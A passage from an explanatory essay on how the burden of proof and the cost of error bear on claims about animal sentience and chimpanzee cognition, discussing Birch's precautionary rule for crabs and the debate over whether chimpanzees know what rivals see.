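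| Decision | B: gain if the animal has the ability | C: loss if it does not | Affirm if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving painkillers after an operation | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Giving puzzles that release food | 3 | 2 | 40% |

The loss in the first row might be the stress of an unnecessary injection, and the loss in the second might be the animal's frustration at a puzzle it cannot solve. An adviser who thought there was a 30% chance that the animals could feel pain and a 30% chance that they could solve the puzzles should recommend the painkillers but not the puzzles.

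One objection is that values should not decide facts. The fact that it would be terrible to ignore crabs' pain if they felt it is not evidence that they do. Some people go further and would keep research on animal sentience, the capacity to have feelings, separate from the politics of animal welfare, arguing that the two have incompatible standards of evidence. Birch replies that this research, like any other, provides evidence but not certainty, that the evidence helps people make better decisions, and that its quality should be high whatever people use it for.

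The formula supports this reply. The probability p comes only from the evidence, while B and C determine how high p must be to justify acting. But the objection applies to the word "affirm". An adviser who tells a government that crabs feel pain, but privately thinks it 10% likely, has misled the government even if protecting crabs is the right policy. The adviser would do better to report the 10% and explain why it is enough to justify protection. Birch's rule is more convincing as a rule about what to do than as one about what scientists should say is true.

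Researchers also disagree about where to set the standard. Birch proposed in 2017 that one credible indicator of sentience in one species should be enough evidence to protect its whole order, such as the one that includes crabs and lobsters. A species could then be protected even if nobody had studied it. Michael Woodruff thought that one indicator was too few. Rachael Brown thought the standard was too strict, because several weak lines of evidence that point the same way should count even if none is convincing alone. Birch later accepted that a single indicator may sometimes call for urgent research rather than immediate protection. He still thought his proposals supported including crabs and their relatives in welfare law, though not microbes.

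### The four rules and the competing chimpanzees

When subordinate chimpanzees go for food that a dominant rival cannot see, they may know what the rival sees or may only follow learned rules about gaze. The different rules about the burden of proof lead to different conclusions:

| Rule | Do chimpanzees know what a rival sees? |
|---|---|
| Keep the simplest: conservative Canon | No, they follow learned rules |
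| Keep the simplest: restraining Canon | Undecided |
| Keep the simplest: fewest evolutionary changes | Yes |
| Start from the best-evidenced explanation | Yes since about 2008, but not in 1997 |
| Have no default | Probably, depending on how many learned rules they would need |
| Count the cost of error | It depends on the decision |

Choosing the simplest explanation leads to three different answers, depending on the version of the Canon or the kind of simplicity. The sceptics' answer follows from the conservative Canon. Their opponents can also appeal to simplicity, because one ability explains all the results, whereas the sceptics may need several rules.

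If the default is the explanation with the best evidence, the burden of proof shifted when Tomasello and Call revised their verdict. On their reading, Povinelli would now have to prove that the chimpanzees only follow rules. That seems unfair to him, because he objects that the same results fit both explanations. If he is right, the additional experiments don't support one over the other.

A researcher with no default can take his objection into account. In the earlier invented example, six passes would raise the probability of understanding from 50% to 94% if the alternative was a set of unspecified rules, but would leave it at 50% if the alternative was one rule stated in advance. Someone who thinks these two alternatives equally likely should arrive at about 65%. The two sides can then argue about how likely it is that one rule covers everything, which is a more useful question than who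 should have the benefit of the doubt.

The consequences of error matter less here than one might expect. A zoo might consider putting up screens so that low-ranking chimpanzees can eat out of sight. Both explanations predict that the animals will use the screens, so the zoo does not need to know which is true. The answer would matter in a case like Tommy's if chimpanzees that think about others suffer more from being alone. Company might then be worth providing even if chimpanzees are fairly unlikely to think about others, as long as it would greatly help one that does and do little harm to one that does not.

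Dewey doubts that everyone should follow the same rule. An individual comparative psychologist cannot justify preferring explanations that stress similarity with humans or ones that stress difference. But Dewey thinks the field learns most when researchers who favor each compete, so each can reasonably follow their own hunch. The research on chimpanzees partly supports this, since Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli's criticism led others to repeat the food competition experiment. But competition between researchers helps only when each side has said which results would count against it.
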